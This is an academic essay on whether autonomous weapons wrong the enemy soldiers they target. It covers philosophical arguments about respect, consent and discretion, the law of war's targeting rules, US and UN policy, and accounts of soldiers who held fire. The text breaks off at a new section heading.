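Two other criticisms concern Nagel's principle itself. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a response also called *Robots and Respect*, argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They add that if a weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, using it fits our ordinary idea of respect. Using it does respect the civilians, but sparing them doesn't satisfy any claim the enemy soldier may have of his own.

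Skerker and colleagues suggest that Sparrow has misread Nagel, who was mainly concerned with why a person is attacked. Attacking a man because he chose to fight respects him in a way that attacking him for his ethnicity or location does not. A machine that can tell combatants from civilians could meet that condition. This seems right about part of Nagel's principle, but he also wanted the attack to show an attitude to the target. That requires somebody who has the attitude, which Nagel could take for granted in 1972.

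### The contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues still think Sparrow's view has merit, and they try to find a firmer basis for it. They begin by asking why soldiers on opposite sides can kill each other without wronging each other.

Their answer starts with a peacetime case. People have a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries, because these institutions protect people's rights. A tourist therefore has no complaint when a foreign police officer makes her obey a lawful order. We can model her as having given up her claim against this treatment, though she never explicitly did so. In war, volunteer soldiers give up their claim against attack by enemy soldiers who follow military norms, and in return they may attack enemy soldiers under the same norms. They don't give up this claim to everyone, so an ordinary civilian who kills a soldier may still wrong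 him. An enemy who kills him wantonly also wrongs him.

Skerker and colleagues then argue that only someone capable of having duties can hold such a permission. Among other things, this person must be able to respond to reasons, appreciate other people's rights, and consider whether to use a right when doing so would harm someone else. Their example is a landlord who is entitled to evict a tenant for unpaid rent but may decide to wait because the tenant is seriously ill. A soldier who holds fire makes a similar decision.

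They set this last ability aside when they first turn to machines, because a weapon can forgo its permission to kill only if it has one, and whether it has one is the question they are trying to answer. Their case rests mostly on the claim that a machine, with no projects or mortality of its own, can't grasp the value of a life. A person knows what his own life means to him and so comes to recognise that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. They think a weapon is less able to do this than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

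The last step is that a soldier can't pass on his permission to kill. A client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not agreed to let him send them to another firm. Likewise, an enemy officer who hands the killing to a machine does something the other side never agreed to. A wounded soldier has no reason to resent the enemy who shot him under the contract, but he may resent the officer who sent a robot. On this account, accuracy can't justify using the robot, because it has no legitimate targets. On the same view, an army of trained dogs, or of children, would also wrong the soldiers it attacked.

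The argument has an advantage over the one about acting for the right reasons. It requires only that the attacker be *able* to act for moral reasons, so it doesn't matter if many soldiers kill from hatred or boredom. But this also means the targeted person is owed rather little. A soldier who could grasp what the death of the man at the stream would mean, but shoots him without considering it, has kept to the contract. The man had at most a chance, because the person aiming at him might have stopped to think.

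A bigger difficulty troubled Sparrow. If the weapon is just a tool, the officer is the attacker and holds the permission. If the weapon is sophisticated enough to be a moral agent, the enemy could give it permission too. Skerker and colleagues reply that there is a middle category of machines that follow the moral rules of war at least as well as soldiers do without being moral agents. They might do so by making fewer factual mistakes and reacting faster, even though they understand nothing about morality.

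Such machines are conceivable, but their good performance doesn't show that they, rather than the officer, do the attacking. The paper also concedes that the objection doesn't apply to unsophisticated weapons. A weapon that follows Rule A, with its fixed threshold of 0.90, looks a lot like a tool. If it kills the man at the stream, he has no complaint under the contract, but strangely, he would have one if the army had bought better software. One might object separately that the crude weapon makes more mistakes.

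Some of the premises will also put readers off. Skerker and colleagues assume that soldiers on both sides have equal permission to kill, which many philosophers now deny, and they defer the question of conscripts, even though conscripts have fought many of the largest wars. They say their aim is to explain why so many people, and soldiers in particular, find the weapons repugnant, not to convert sceptics. The account is more convincing as an explanation of that reaction.

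One could also accept the contract but dispute its terms. If machines recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, every soldier would have something to gain from letting the other side use them. Skerker and colleagues answer that nobody can waive a right in favour of a toaster. But a soldier could instead permit the enemy officer to use such a weapon, just as he permits the officer to use a missile. Ruling this out requires showing that the officer is no longer the attacker, so the contract argument still depends on the question that Sparrow left open.

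### The person in the moral room

Eggert raises a puzzle about a targeted person's rights. Normally, violating a right means breaching a duty. An autonomous weapon has no duties, so if it kills someone who had a right to live, and no human is to blame, it isn't clear that anyone has violated that right.

She considers three responses. We could call the death bad luck, like a lightning strike or a shark attack, but then the victim's rights would seem to make no difference. We could follow Judith Thomson, who thought that something without moral agency can violate a right, but Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder could then violate one too. Or we could program the machine to behave *as though* it had duties. She introduces her "moral room", whose occupant answers moral problems from a rulebook, to discuss this third option.

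Eggert thinks the room lacks what she calls moral receptiveness, which has three parts:

- **perceiving** moral features of a situation as moral ones
- **reasoning** about how they bear on each other, including in situations for which nobody has prepared
- **caring** about getting the decision right, and having scruples about getting it wrong

A very good rulebook might reproduce much of the reasoning. It would reproduce less of the perception, because the occupant of the room could match the entry for "combatant, alone" to the right answer without seeing that anything serious was at stake. Caring is the hardest to reproduce with rules. Eggert says that some things *should* be difficult, and subtracting 1 for a man's life isn't difficult for a machine. She also argues that people owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents who can want to do the right thing. We wouldn't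 appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, for example, though nobody objects to a machine that sorts recycling.

The example of the judge has the same weakness as that of the sociopathic soldier, since we would expect a psychopath to hand down bad sentences. We can repair it by imagining a defendant who learns that his judge slept through the trial and that the clerk read out a sentence from a table. He has grounds for complaint even if an attentive judge would have given the same sentence. It is less obvious whether this carries over to war, because an enemy soldier, unlike a defendant, has no recognised right to a hearing.

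Eggert's puzzle mostly concerns people who have a right not to be harmed. Morally liable combatants lack that right, but the puzzle may also cover lawful targets who aren't morally liable. Eggert treats machines' lack of receptiveness as a reason against handing them decisions about harming people, though she thinks saving lives could outweigh it.

### Someone to ask the question

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, compares killing in war to a legal decision. He argues that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate in "each and every case". He understands due process as a right to question the rules and whether they fit the circumstances, and to appeal to human understanding. He doesn't think a machine can apply laws, because they are written for people to interpret.

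Zając replies that it makes no sense to call a process arbitrary if it reliably follows the law of war, because an arbitrary process would sometimes break the law. This answers the complaint that machines would pick targets capriciously, but not the complaint that nobody is there to ask whether the rule ought to apply in a particular case.

The man at the stream can't ask, since he doesn't know that anything is aiming at him. Someone would have to ask on his behalf, and Anthony Pfaff (2019), a retired US Army colonel, describes how this might work in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge. A human judge can imagine herself in the defendant's position and ask whether she would have done the same, which sometimes gives her a new reason to act or not to act. A machine may consider far more data, but somebody has decided beforehand which data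 are relevant. Pfaff notes that the European Union already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and he finds it even stranger to let a machine decide whether someone lives.

Pfaff goes further in a footnote, where he says that machines may learn to recognise many relevant factors, but that they would then be considering reasons to harm and not reasons not to harm. This is too strong as a general claim, because Rule B already contains a factor that counts against killing. It is more plausible for considerations that nobody chose beforehand. If the man at the stream starts to cry, a soldier may find that this matters to him, though he had never thought about it before and might not be able to defend it afterwards.

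Pfaff nevertheless opposes a ban, and his argument also concerns what people owe to the individual. He borrows Arthur Applbaum's principle that people who follow a rule can be acting for someone's sake if following it sometimes benefits that person and never disadvantages him. Pfaff argues that if autonomous weapons are more precise and never kill out of rage or fatigue, they put nobody at greater risk, so using them can show respect.

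But autonomous weapons do put someone at greater risk, the man a human soldier would have spared. Suppose that out of every 1,000 enemy soldiers, human troops would wrongly kill 50 who had surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight, and would spare 20 whom they could lawfully have killed. Autonomous weapons would wrongly kill only 10, but would spare none. There would be 40 fewer wrongful deaths and 20 more lawful ones, so each enemy soldier's risk of death would fall by 2 percentage points. Before the battle, every one of them would have reason to prefer the machines. Once it began, 20 men would die who would otherwise have lived, and it would be hard to justify this to them as being for their own sake. Someone who judges by the risks in advance will side with Pfaff, but someone who thinks each person has his own claim at the moment of attack will not, because a benefit to the other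 980 doesn't satisfy that claim.

### Real soldiers and imaginary ones

In all these arguments, the human attacker is highly capable. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks the critics have invented a soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, feels no hatred or panic, and does what he has decided to do. Heller cites decades of psychological research to show that real people aren't like this, least of all in combat, where bias, fear and exhaustion distort their decisions. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers ever have.

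Heller is probably right that critics often compare actual machines with ideal soldiers. This seriously weakens arguments that humans will make better decisions. It weakens the contract argument less, because that argument needs soldiers who can grasp the value of a life, and a biased, frightened man usually can. Better compliance with the law doesn't settle the matter either, because the law allows the attack on the man at the stream. Still, a terrified soldier under fire with two seconds to decide can barely consider another man's life, and a critic who insists on that ability is asking civilians to accept more mistakes in return for very little.

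Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, concede to Heller that people shouldn't treat the weapons as if they were human, that many of the problems have precedents, and that one must start from soldiers as they are, with their moral and cognitive flaws. They also agree that having a human supervise the weapon doesn't solve every problem.

Their disagreement is clearer in an earlier article, *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz 2023), which argues that the absence of emotion that defenders count as a virtue was also present in some of the worst systematic killing in history, which people carried out calmly and by procedure. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons encourage their users to think less of the people they target, and gradually weaken the users' own moral agency. They also accuse defenders of idealising the machines, much as Heller accuses critics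 of idealising soldiers.

This is largely a prediction about what armies will become, and historical parallels can't establish it. Massacres carried out by procedure usually aimed to kill innocent people, and a weapon that obeys the law of war wouldn't. But the prediction does affect what a targeted person is owed. According to Skerker and colleagues, an officer is permitted to kill because he can appreciate what he is doing. If he approves 200 launches in a shift and has stopped picturing the people they target, he still has that ability in principle, but the targets don't benefit from it.

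Zając's more direct objection is that an enemy has a right to certain treatment but no right to be thought of in a certain way. This would apply even if soldiers were as thoughtful as the critics suppose. Human Rights Watch has argued that anyone who takes a life must first truly understand its value. Zając doubts that more than a tiny fraction of soldiers have ever met this standard, and notes that nobody could check whether they had. He says others owe a combatant only what the law of war gives him: protection from needless killing and suffering, and safety once he surrenders or can no longer fight. In his view, the people who write these rules need to appreciate the value of life, but the people who follow them don't have to.

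Zając argues similarly about dignity. Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the use of unmanned systems for law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). He also argued that autonomous weapons reduce an enemy in war to an object. Zając answers that soldiers attack their enemies as threats, not as objects, and that a threat leaves little room for acknowledging anyone's worth. He is also inclined to think that nobody can violate a person's dignity without violating one of their rights.

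Zając is surely right that a dying man has no claim to his killer's private feelings. But the choice of who decides is distinct from both the decider's thoughts and the target's treatment. The defendant whose judge fell asleep is complaining that the judge wasn't awake, which can be checked without knowing what the judge felt. Similarly, a targeted soldier might have a claim that a person able to hold fire makes the decision, whatever that person thinks at the time. Zając could reply that the law of war gives soldiers no such claim, but the question is whether it should. His remark about threats also fits the machine-gunner better than the man at the stream, who is dangerous only because he will be back with his unit by evening.

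### Artillery and long-range missiles

Any such claim must fit what people think about weapons that armies already use. Paul Scharre, whom Pfaff quotes, finds the appeal to dignity almost bizarre, since no tradition gives soldiers a right to a dignified death at the hands of their enemies. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes AI as the latest step in a long development, from artillery through strategic bombing to precision missiles, that has put more and more distance between those who kill and those who die. On that account, AI speeds up the process but does not change the underlying morality. Sharkey (2018) opposes autonomous weapons and agrees that they can offend against human dignity, but notes that other weapons do so too and advises other opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

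Weapons differ in what the user chooses to attack and in whether the user can respond in time to new information about the target.

| Weapon | What a person chooses to attack | Can he respond to something new about the target? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rifle | this man | yes, until he fires |
| Artillery aimed at a map reference | a place and whoever is there | only before firing, and only if someone can see the place |
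| Long-range missile | a set of coordinates | rarely |
| Anti-personnel mine | whoever steps on it | no |
| Autonomous weapon | a type of target in an area | only if someone is watching and can step in |

If every target is owed a decision about him in particular, then gunners and missile crews also fail to provide it. One can accept this conclusion, and Sparrow remarks that the comparison may leave people more uneasy about mines and long-range killing, and no more comfortable with robots. But then the objection applies to much of modern warfare, and an army that intends to keep its artillery has no special reason to give up autonomous weapons. If the target is owed only that a responsible person released the weapon, artillery meets the requirement, but so do many autonomous weapons.

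Skerker and colleagues try to distinguish autonomous weapons from long-range weapons controlled by people. A missile officer on a submarine may never see the people he kills, but he chooses the target himself and can think about what their deaths will mean. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so nobody who can think about those deaths makes that choice. But an artillery officer who orders a barrage on a wood doesn't choose among the people in it either, and the shells hit whoever is there. An autonomous weapon sent to the same wood would pick out the soldiers and might spare a shepherd. It would be strange if its ability to spare someone else gave the soldiers a complaint about the weapon that they didn't have about the shells.

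What a targeted person loses therefore seems to depend on what the autonomous weapon replaces. Soldiers in the wood lose very little if the alternative was a barrage, since no gunner would have noticed anything about them. The man at the stream loses more if the alternative was a patrol, since someone on it would have had him in view for a minute or two and might have found a reason to let him finish washing.

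## Legal texts: the law of war permits killing without requiring it

The law of war would allow that patrol to shoot the man at the stream or to let him finish washing. It prohibits many uses of force and permits many others, but it generally imposes no duty to attack anyone. An army can order its soldiers to attack and punish them for refusing, but then the duty comes from the army. Any reason the law gives not to kill him has to come from its prohibitions, and most of those protect other people.

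### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The principle of distinction requires armies to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and it prohibits intentional attacks on civilians. This prohibition works as a defeater, so no military advantage can justify such an attack. A similar rule protects enemy soldiers, but only once they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

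Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. *Handle With Care* (Eggert 2022) points out that the word "excessive" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Under this rule, civilian deaths weigh against an attack but a large enough advantage outweighs them, so they work more like reasons against harm than like defeaters, which would cancel the attack's justification. But an attack can only pass or fail the test. If two deaths would be acceptable and four would be excessive, an attack that kills two passes, and the test gives the attacker no further reason to avoid those two deaths.

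The rules on precautions treat civilian harm as a reason against an attack. Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. These duties are meant to uncover, in time, any facts that would remove the permission to attack. Attackers must also choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. Suppose bombing a radio mast at noon would kill two cleaners, which is proportionate, while bombing it at midnight would kill nobody and be just as useful. The army has to wait until midnight. The cleaners' lives count against the noon attack even though killing them could have been lawful.

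A weapon following Rule A attacks whenever the target is probably a combatant and civilian harm is proportionate. It would therefore break the law in some cases, for example by bombing the mast at noon. A designer could fix this by adding a search for less harmful options, but the revised rule would still give no weight to the soldier's life.

| Rule | How it works | Whom it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
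| Distinction | defeater | civilians |
| Protection of those out of the fight | defeater | soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight |
| Proportionality | reason against harm, up to a threshold | civilians |
| Precautions | partly a search for defeaters, partly a reason against harm | civilians |
| Ban on unnecessary suffering | limits the choice of weapons and methods | combatants, from needless pain or injury |

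The last rule is the only one in the table that protects soldiers who are still fighting. It forbids weapons and methods that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, so an army may not use a bullet designed to make wounds worse. The rule concerns how a soldier suffers more than whether he dies, so a weapon that killed the man at the stream instantly would not violate it.

### Whether soldiers must capture when they can

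The man is alone and undressed, so a patrol could probably take him prisoner. Lawyers disagree about whether the law would then forbid killing him.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) explain in *Programmed to Obey* that no treaty rule expressly requires soldiers to capture a fighter instead of killing him. In its 2009 guidance on people who take a direct part in hostilities, the ICRC tried to derive such a duty from the general principles of humanity and military necessity. It said that attackers should use the least harmful means, even against legitimate targets. W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, accused the ICRC in the title of his reply of having "no mandate" and "no expertise", and important states and commentators also largely rejected the guidance. In 2013 Ryan Goodman argued that the law already contains an implicit duty to wound or capture in some circumstances. Michael Schmitt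 answered that it contains no such duty, express or implied.

If Goodman is right, the law does give some weight to an enemy soldier's life, much as morality forbids killing an attacker when breaking his arm would stop him just as surely. But a duty to capture a soldier is not a reason to hold fire and let him go. A patrol that captures him still takes him out of the fighting, while one that lets him go gives up that advantage for his sake, which nobody in this dispute thinks the law requires.

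The weapon overhead can't take prisoners, so even on Goodman's view, its operators might have a duty to capture the man only if a patrol were close enough to reach him. An army that replaced its patrols with drones would have fewer opportunities to capture people, and so perhaps fewer duties to do so.

### A ceiling that practice usually stays below

Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on the freedom the law leaves not to kill. Like Purves and his co-authors, they want an objection that would still hold if the technology improved, so they grant that autonomous weapons might comply with the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. They worry about what would happen if the weapons did no more than comply.

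In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, a summary of their article, Shany and Shereshevsky describe the law as setting a "ceiling" on harm in war. The "floor" is the harm that armies actually inflict under the law's permissions. It is normally below the ceiling because people often decline to use force that the law allows. Similarly, if the speed limit is 70 and traffic averages 62, a car that always drives at 70 breaks no law, but if every car did the same, the average speed would rise.

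A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it identifies would turn the law's permission to attack into an instruction. Each attack might be lawful, but the war would come closer to a total war against everyone the law allows an army to kill. Shany and Shereshevsky think this would damage the law's humanitarian purpose, because its drafters tolerated violence as a compromise and never encouraged armies to use all the force they could.

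The argument assumes that autonomous weapons would be programmed to use all the force the law allows, but they could use less. Soldiers also leave lawful targets alone because they are short of ammunition or because the target isn't worth the risk, and an army of machines would have to economise as well. Commanders can also issue rules of engagement that are narrower than the law, for example by forbidding attacks on anyone more than 2 km from a bridge. A weapon could follow such an order without any change to its design. But unplanned restraint would disappear, such as a soldier's decision to spare a man who is well within the 2 km.

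The law leaves the choice of whether to kill a lawful target to the soldier and to others in the chain of command. A general who sends out weapons to attack every lawful target in a valley has arguably made that choice about hundreds of people at once. The law of war would allow him to give soldiers the same order, but some of them, unlike the weapons, might not carry it out.

### Choice without reasons

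Their second argument, about human dignity, depends on that possibility. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that once a machine makes the final decision, neither the people who launched it nor the people it targets can reasonably believe that things might turn out differently. They borrow Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is partly the author of his own life. If a soldier can refuse to fire, he keeps some of that authorship and the person he is aiming at keeps some hope.

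Others had made related points before Shany and Shereshevsky. Leveringhaus defends the freedom not to pull the trigger, Christof Heyns feared that lives would be lost because machines lack human restraint, and the examples come from Michael Walzer's stories of soldiers who held fire. Unlike these three, Shany and Shereshevsky care little about why a soldier refuses. His refusal counts whether he feels compassion, wants to limit the carnage so that the two sides can make peace sooner, is confused, acts on a whim, or refuses for "no apparent reason at all".

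Strictly speaking, Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is about whether a soldier could have done otherwise, not about his reasons. A soldier who shot or spared people on a whim would meet that condition, though Purves and colleagues would fault him for not acting for the right reasons. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore don't have to show that soldiers are compassionate, and they don't need a theory of what a machine can take as a reason. They also avoid the usual reply to arguments from compassion, which is that soldiers feel anger and cruelty too.

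But if a whim is good enough, a random number seems good enough too. Suppose a weapon spares each lawful target with a probability of 5 per cent. Its decisions aren't fixed in advance, and the man at the stream has as much hope as he would with soldiers who spared 1 man in 20 on a whim. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that no human being is exercising agency. That is true, but their argument then rests on the attacker's freedom and no longer on the targeted man's hope. It seems odd to protect a whim for the attacker's sake when somebody else's life depends on it. Perhaps it matters more that the attacker can be moved by something about the man in front of him, and the argument would then depend on reasons again.

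### Two hundred lawful targets

The argument also has a drawback, as an invented example shows. Suppose an army encounters 200 lawful targets. Human soldiers spare 1 in 20 of them and wrongly kill 8 civilians, while a machine spares none and wrongly kills 3. A third option is to instruct the same machine to spare 1 in 20.

| | Lawful targets killed | Civilians wrongly killed | All deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
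| Soldiers | 190 | 8 | 198 |
| Machine that spares none | 200 | 3 | 203 |
| Machine that spares 1 in 20 | 190 | 3 | 193 |

Replacing the soldiers with the first machine saves 5 civilians and costs the lives of 10 enemy soldiers. The total number of deaths rises by 5, but few people would simply add them up. Let *w* be the weight of an enemy soldier's life, where a civilian's life counts as 1. If only these deaths matter, the machine is better when

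*10w < 5,* or *w < 0.5.*

Someone who thinks a lawful target's life counts for nothing will choose the machine, while someone who discounts it by half, as in the earlier example of the attacker on the ledge, will find the two options equal. The ten men the soldiers spare may fight again. If they go on to kill 2 people whose lives count fully, the soldiers' option gets worse by 2, and the machine is better as long as *w* is below 0.7.

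For Shany and Shereshevsky, something else is missing from the calculation. The other 190 men die either way, but with human soldiers each of them faced someone who could have declined to shoot. Let *v* be the value of that for each lawful target, again in units of one civilian life. The machine is then better only if

*10w + 200v < 5,*

leaving aside any later killings. If *w* is 0.3, the lives of the ten men count for 3, and *v* has to be less than 0.01. So even if the possibility of refusal is worth only a little more than a hundredth of a civilian's life per target, it tips the balance towards the soldiers. One could take this as a sign of how much the possibility matters when it affects so many people. It could just as well make one suspicious of giving it any fixed value, because the families of 5 civilians would want to know what they got in return.

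The machine raises each enemy soldier's risk of being killed from 95 to 100 per cent, and only civilians benefit. In the example used to test Pfaff's view, that risk fell because machines respected surrender more reliably. The result also depends heavily on how often human soldiers hold fire. If they spared 1 in 100 lawful targets instead of 1 in 20, the machine would kill only 2 more of those targets than they would, and the case for using soldiers would depend almost entirely on *v*.

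### Three limits

Shany and Shereshevsky accept that saving enough lives could outweigh their argument, and they don't ask for an absolute ban. They want states to make a strong case for the weapons before using them, for instance in the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

They also accept that machines which sometimes refrained from lawful attacks would weaken it. In the table, the third option kills as many lawful targets as the soldiers and fewer civilians, so the argument about the ceiling gives little reason to object to it. The argument about choice may still apply, because the restraint would also be programmed. Shany and Shereshevsky call the effect on that argument "less clear". They see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, and they worry that a machine trained to imitate human mercy might also learn human fear and vengefulness. That worry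 doesn't apply to a simple instruction to spare 1 in 20, though such an instruction might spare the wrong people, since the selection needn't depend on anything about them.

The third limit is that the argument mostly does not apply to decision-support systems. Critics of these systems fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. If software indicates that a block of flats contains a weapons cache and no civilians, a commander in the middle of a battle may not question it. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the evidence on such deference mixed. They cite, for example, an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which national security experts were less willing to start military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence.

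Even if commanders do defer to the software, it has only classified the target as lawful. They still have to decide whether to attack. A commander can fully trust the software's identification of the man at the stream and still let him go.

People who discuss automation bias often miss this useful distinction. But Shany and Shereshevsky also argue that the formal ability to refuse is enough, even under heavy pressure, partly because the law already holds soldiers responsible for crimes committed under pressure. If so, their objection applies to fewer autonomous weapons than it seems to, because they count a person "on the loop", who can step in but needn't approve each attack, as having meaningful control. A supervisor who watches forty drones and has never pressed the abort button has the formal ability to refuse, yet the men below are about as likely to be spared as they would be without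 a supervisor.

### Lawful killing that is still wrong

Eggert also thinks compliance with the law of war is too low a standard, but for a different reason. Shany and Shereshevsky value what soldiers do with the freedom the law leaves them, while Eggert is concerned that the law permits killing people who have a moral right not to be killed.

The law gives both sides the same permissions, whoever started the war. Russian soldiers in Ukraine may lawfully kill Ukrainian soldiers, who have not lost their right to life by defending their country. Russian soldiers may also cause civilian deaths as a side effect if these are proportionate to the advantage Russia gains. Eggert calls this morally absurd, since no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal.

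She nevertheless thinks the law is right to treat human soldiers this way. It is often hard to be certain which side is just, and soldiers under fire can't investigate which of their enemies are morally innocent. Some soldiers fight under duress or because their government lied to them, and it would be unfair to forbid people who aren't to blame from defending their lives. Eggert argues that none of this applies to a robot, which can't be innocent or guilty and doesn't struggle to do the right thing in terrible conditions. So the fact that a soldier may lawfully kill someone doesn't show that the law should let a machine do it.

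She considers the objection that an autonomous weapon is only a weapon, and that the officer who launches it may be as confused or misled as any soldier. She replies that a law suited to human conduct needn't suit automated conduct. That is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because an officer who has been lied to about the war is just as deceived when he sends a drone as when he fires a rifle. Her point about self-defence is more convincing. A soldier who faces an enemy may have to kill him or die, but a drone has no life to defend. Where no one on its side is in immediate danger, one of the main reasons for the law's leniency doesn't apply.

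Eggert suggests several remedies. States could allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects, or to use only non-lethal force against people. They could also adopt separate, stricter rules for machines, though she admits that these would be very hard to put into practice. Such rules would allow a machine to harm people only if they were overwhelmingly likely to be morally liable, which in effect adds another defeater. A weapon that followed these rules would spare the man at the stream if he was fighting in a just war, but if he was liable, it would have no more reason to spare him than under Rule A. A ban on attacking people would protect him in both cases without requiring the weapon to weigh anything.

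### A duty to decide, and the right to life

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), argue that autonomous weapons are already unlawful. They draw on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. In many legal systems, an official with the power to decide individual cases must consider each one. If a licensing officer turns down every applicant from a certain street without reading the forms, a court may overturn her decisions, even if most of the applicants would have failed anyway. On this view, people with the power to kill in war must also use their judgement, and can't replace it with a rule fixed beforehand.

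Shany and Shereshevsky require only that someone could have refused, whereas a duty to exercise discretion requires someone to consider whether to refuse. The duty therefore comes closer to requiring that somebody treat the target's life as a reason not to attack, though an official could also fulfil it by carefully considering only whether the attack is legal.

Shany and Shereshevsky doubt that such arguments can distinguish machines from soldiers sharply enough. The people who program and launch a weapon have also made a decision, and a soldier at the front may just fire at coordinates that a distant command centre sends him. Perhaps the best answer is that the soldier and the command centre can each reconsider until he fires, but whether they can depends on how the army works in practice.

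In General Comment 36, on the right to life, the Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, found that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It said states shouldn't develop and use them unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life and other international law. Compassion is much closer to a reason against harm than anything in the rules on targeting, because a person can feel it for a lawful target. But the committee left the difficult questions open, and a general comment, which interprets a treaty, doesn't bind states as the treaty itself does.

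In war, the more specialised law of war usually takes priority over human rights law. Shany, who served on the committee at the time, and Shereshevsky argue that the two do not conflict here, because the law of war has no rule for or against human control. Human rights law could therefore supply one. They admit that states may not accept this. They are also wary of deriving a duty from the law of war's general principle of humanity, since military lawyers could then stretch the principle of military necessity in the same way, for instance to justify attacks on a militant group's financial assets. They would prefer states to write a new rule.

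### Human judgement in official policy

States often promise to keep human judgement over the use of force, but rarely specify what the human should judge. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the phrase has no agreed definition and doesn't require constant control by an operator. In 2016 the US government said it had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

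The directive also requires weapons to stay within the time and area their commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request further input from an operator. This would protect a man outside the area, but the man at the stream is inside it, and the commander may have exercised all the judgement the directive requires before anyone knew the man was there.

This version of the directive dates from January 2023 and may not last. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement.

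International texts have mostly linked human involvement to compliance with the law. The guiding principles that the UN expert group adopted in 2019 call for human-machine interaction that ensures lawful use, and for a responsible chain of human command. A person who checks only for legality will look for facts that would make an attack unlawful and, if he finds none, let it go ahead. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, went further in 2021. In a joint submission that Eggert quotes, they urged governments to ask whether they should use a weapon as well as whether they lawfully could, though they were asking about weapons, not particular targets.

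In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the governments couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. If the drafters want human judgement to protect lawful targets as well as civilians, they will have to require that someone be able to call off a lawful attack.

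## Testimony: soldiers who chose not to shoot

Soldiers have called off lawful attacks when no rule required it, and a few of them later wrote down why. Critics and defenders of autonomous weapons keep citing the same few stories, most of which Michael Walzer collected in a section on "naked soldiers" in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The stories are the closest thing to evidence that people treat an enemy's life as a reason not to kill him, so the reasons the soldiers gave matter.

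### Five stories from the trenches

The best-known testimony comes from the Spanish Civil War. In *Looking back on the Spanish war*, Orwell (1943) describes going out before dawn with another man to snipe at the Fascist trenches near Huesca. When it got light, they were still in a ditch about a hundred yards from the enemy, with two hundred yards of almost bare ground behind them. Then some Republican aeroplanes came over, and an enemy soldier, probably a messenger, climbed out and ran along the parapet in plain sight, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He explains that he had come to shoot "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

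The runner was a lawful target, and being half-dressed did not remove the reason to shoot him, since he could still deliver a message. Orwell says he held fire *partly* because of the trousers. He was also a poor shot, and he was "thinking chiefly" about getting back to his own trench while the enemy watched the aeroplanes. The version of the passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote from Walzer leaves out the clause about getting back, which makes the trousers look more decisive than they were. Perhaps Orwell himself couldn't have said whether he would have fired if he had been a better shot with a safer way back.

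Two of the other stories are from the First World War and involve no bloodshed. In a letter of 1917, the poet Wilfred Owen describes his company lining a bank to meet an attack and seeing one German running towards them with his head down. He looked so funny that nobody offered to shoot him. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette, which made Lussu want one too. He felt that leading a hundred men against another hundred was war, but picking out one man and shooting him was closer to murder. He asked the corporal beside him to shoot instead, and the corporal also refused.

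At Anzio in 1944, some British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view of them. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. Heller points out that their sergeant objected, saying they should have killed the man because he would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were.

The fifth story is the closest to the man at the stream. Robert Graves was sniping in France when he saw a German taking a bath several hundred yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, a better shot, who killed the German. Graves evidently took the man's nakedness as a reason not to shoot him, but it seems to have been a reason against doing it *himself*, since he would have kept the rifle if he had cared mainly about whether the man lived.

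### A fleeing army and a girl with two goats

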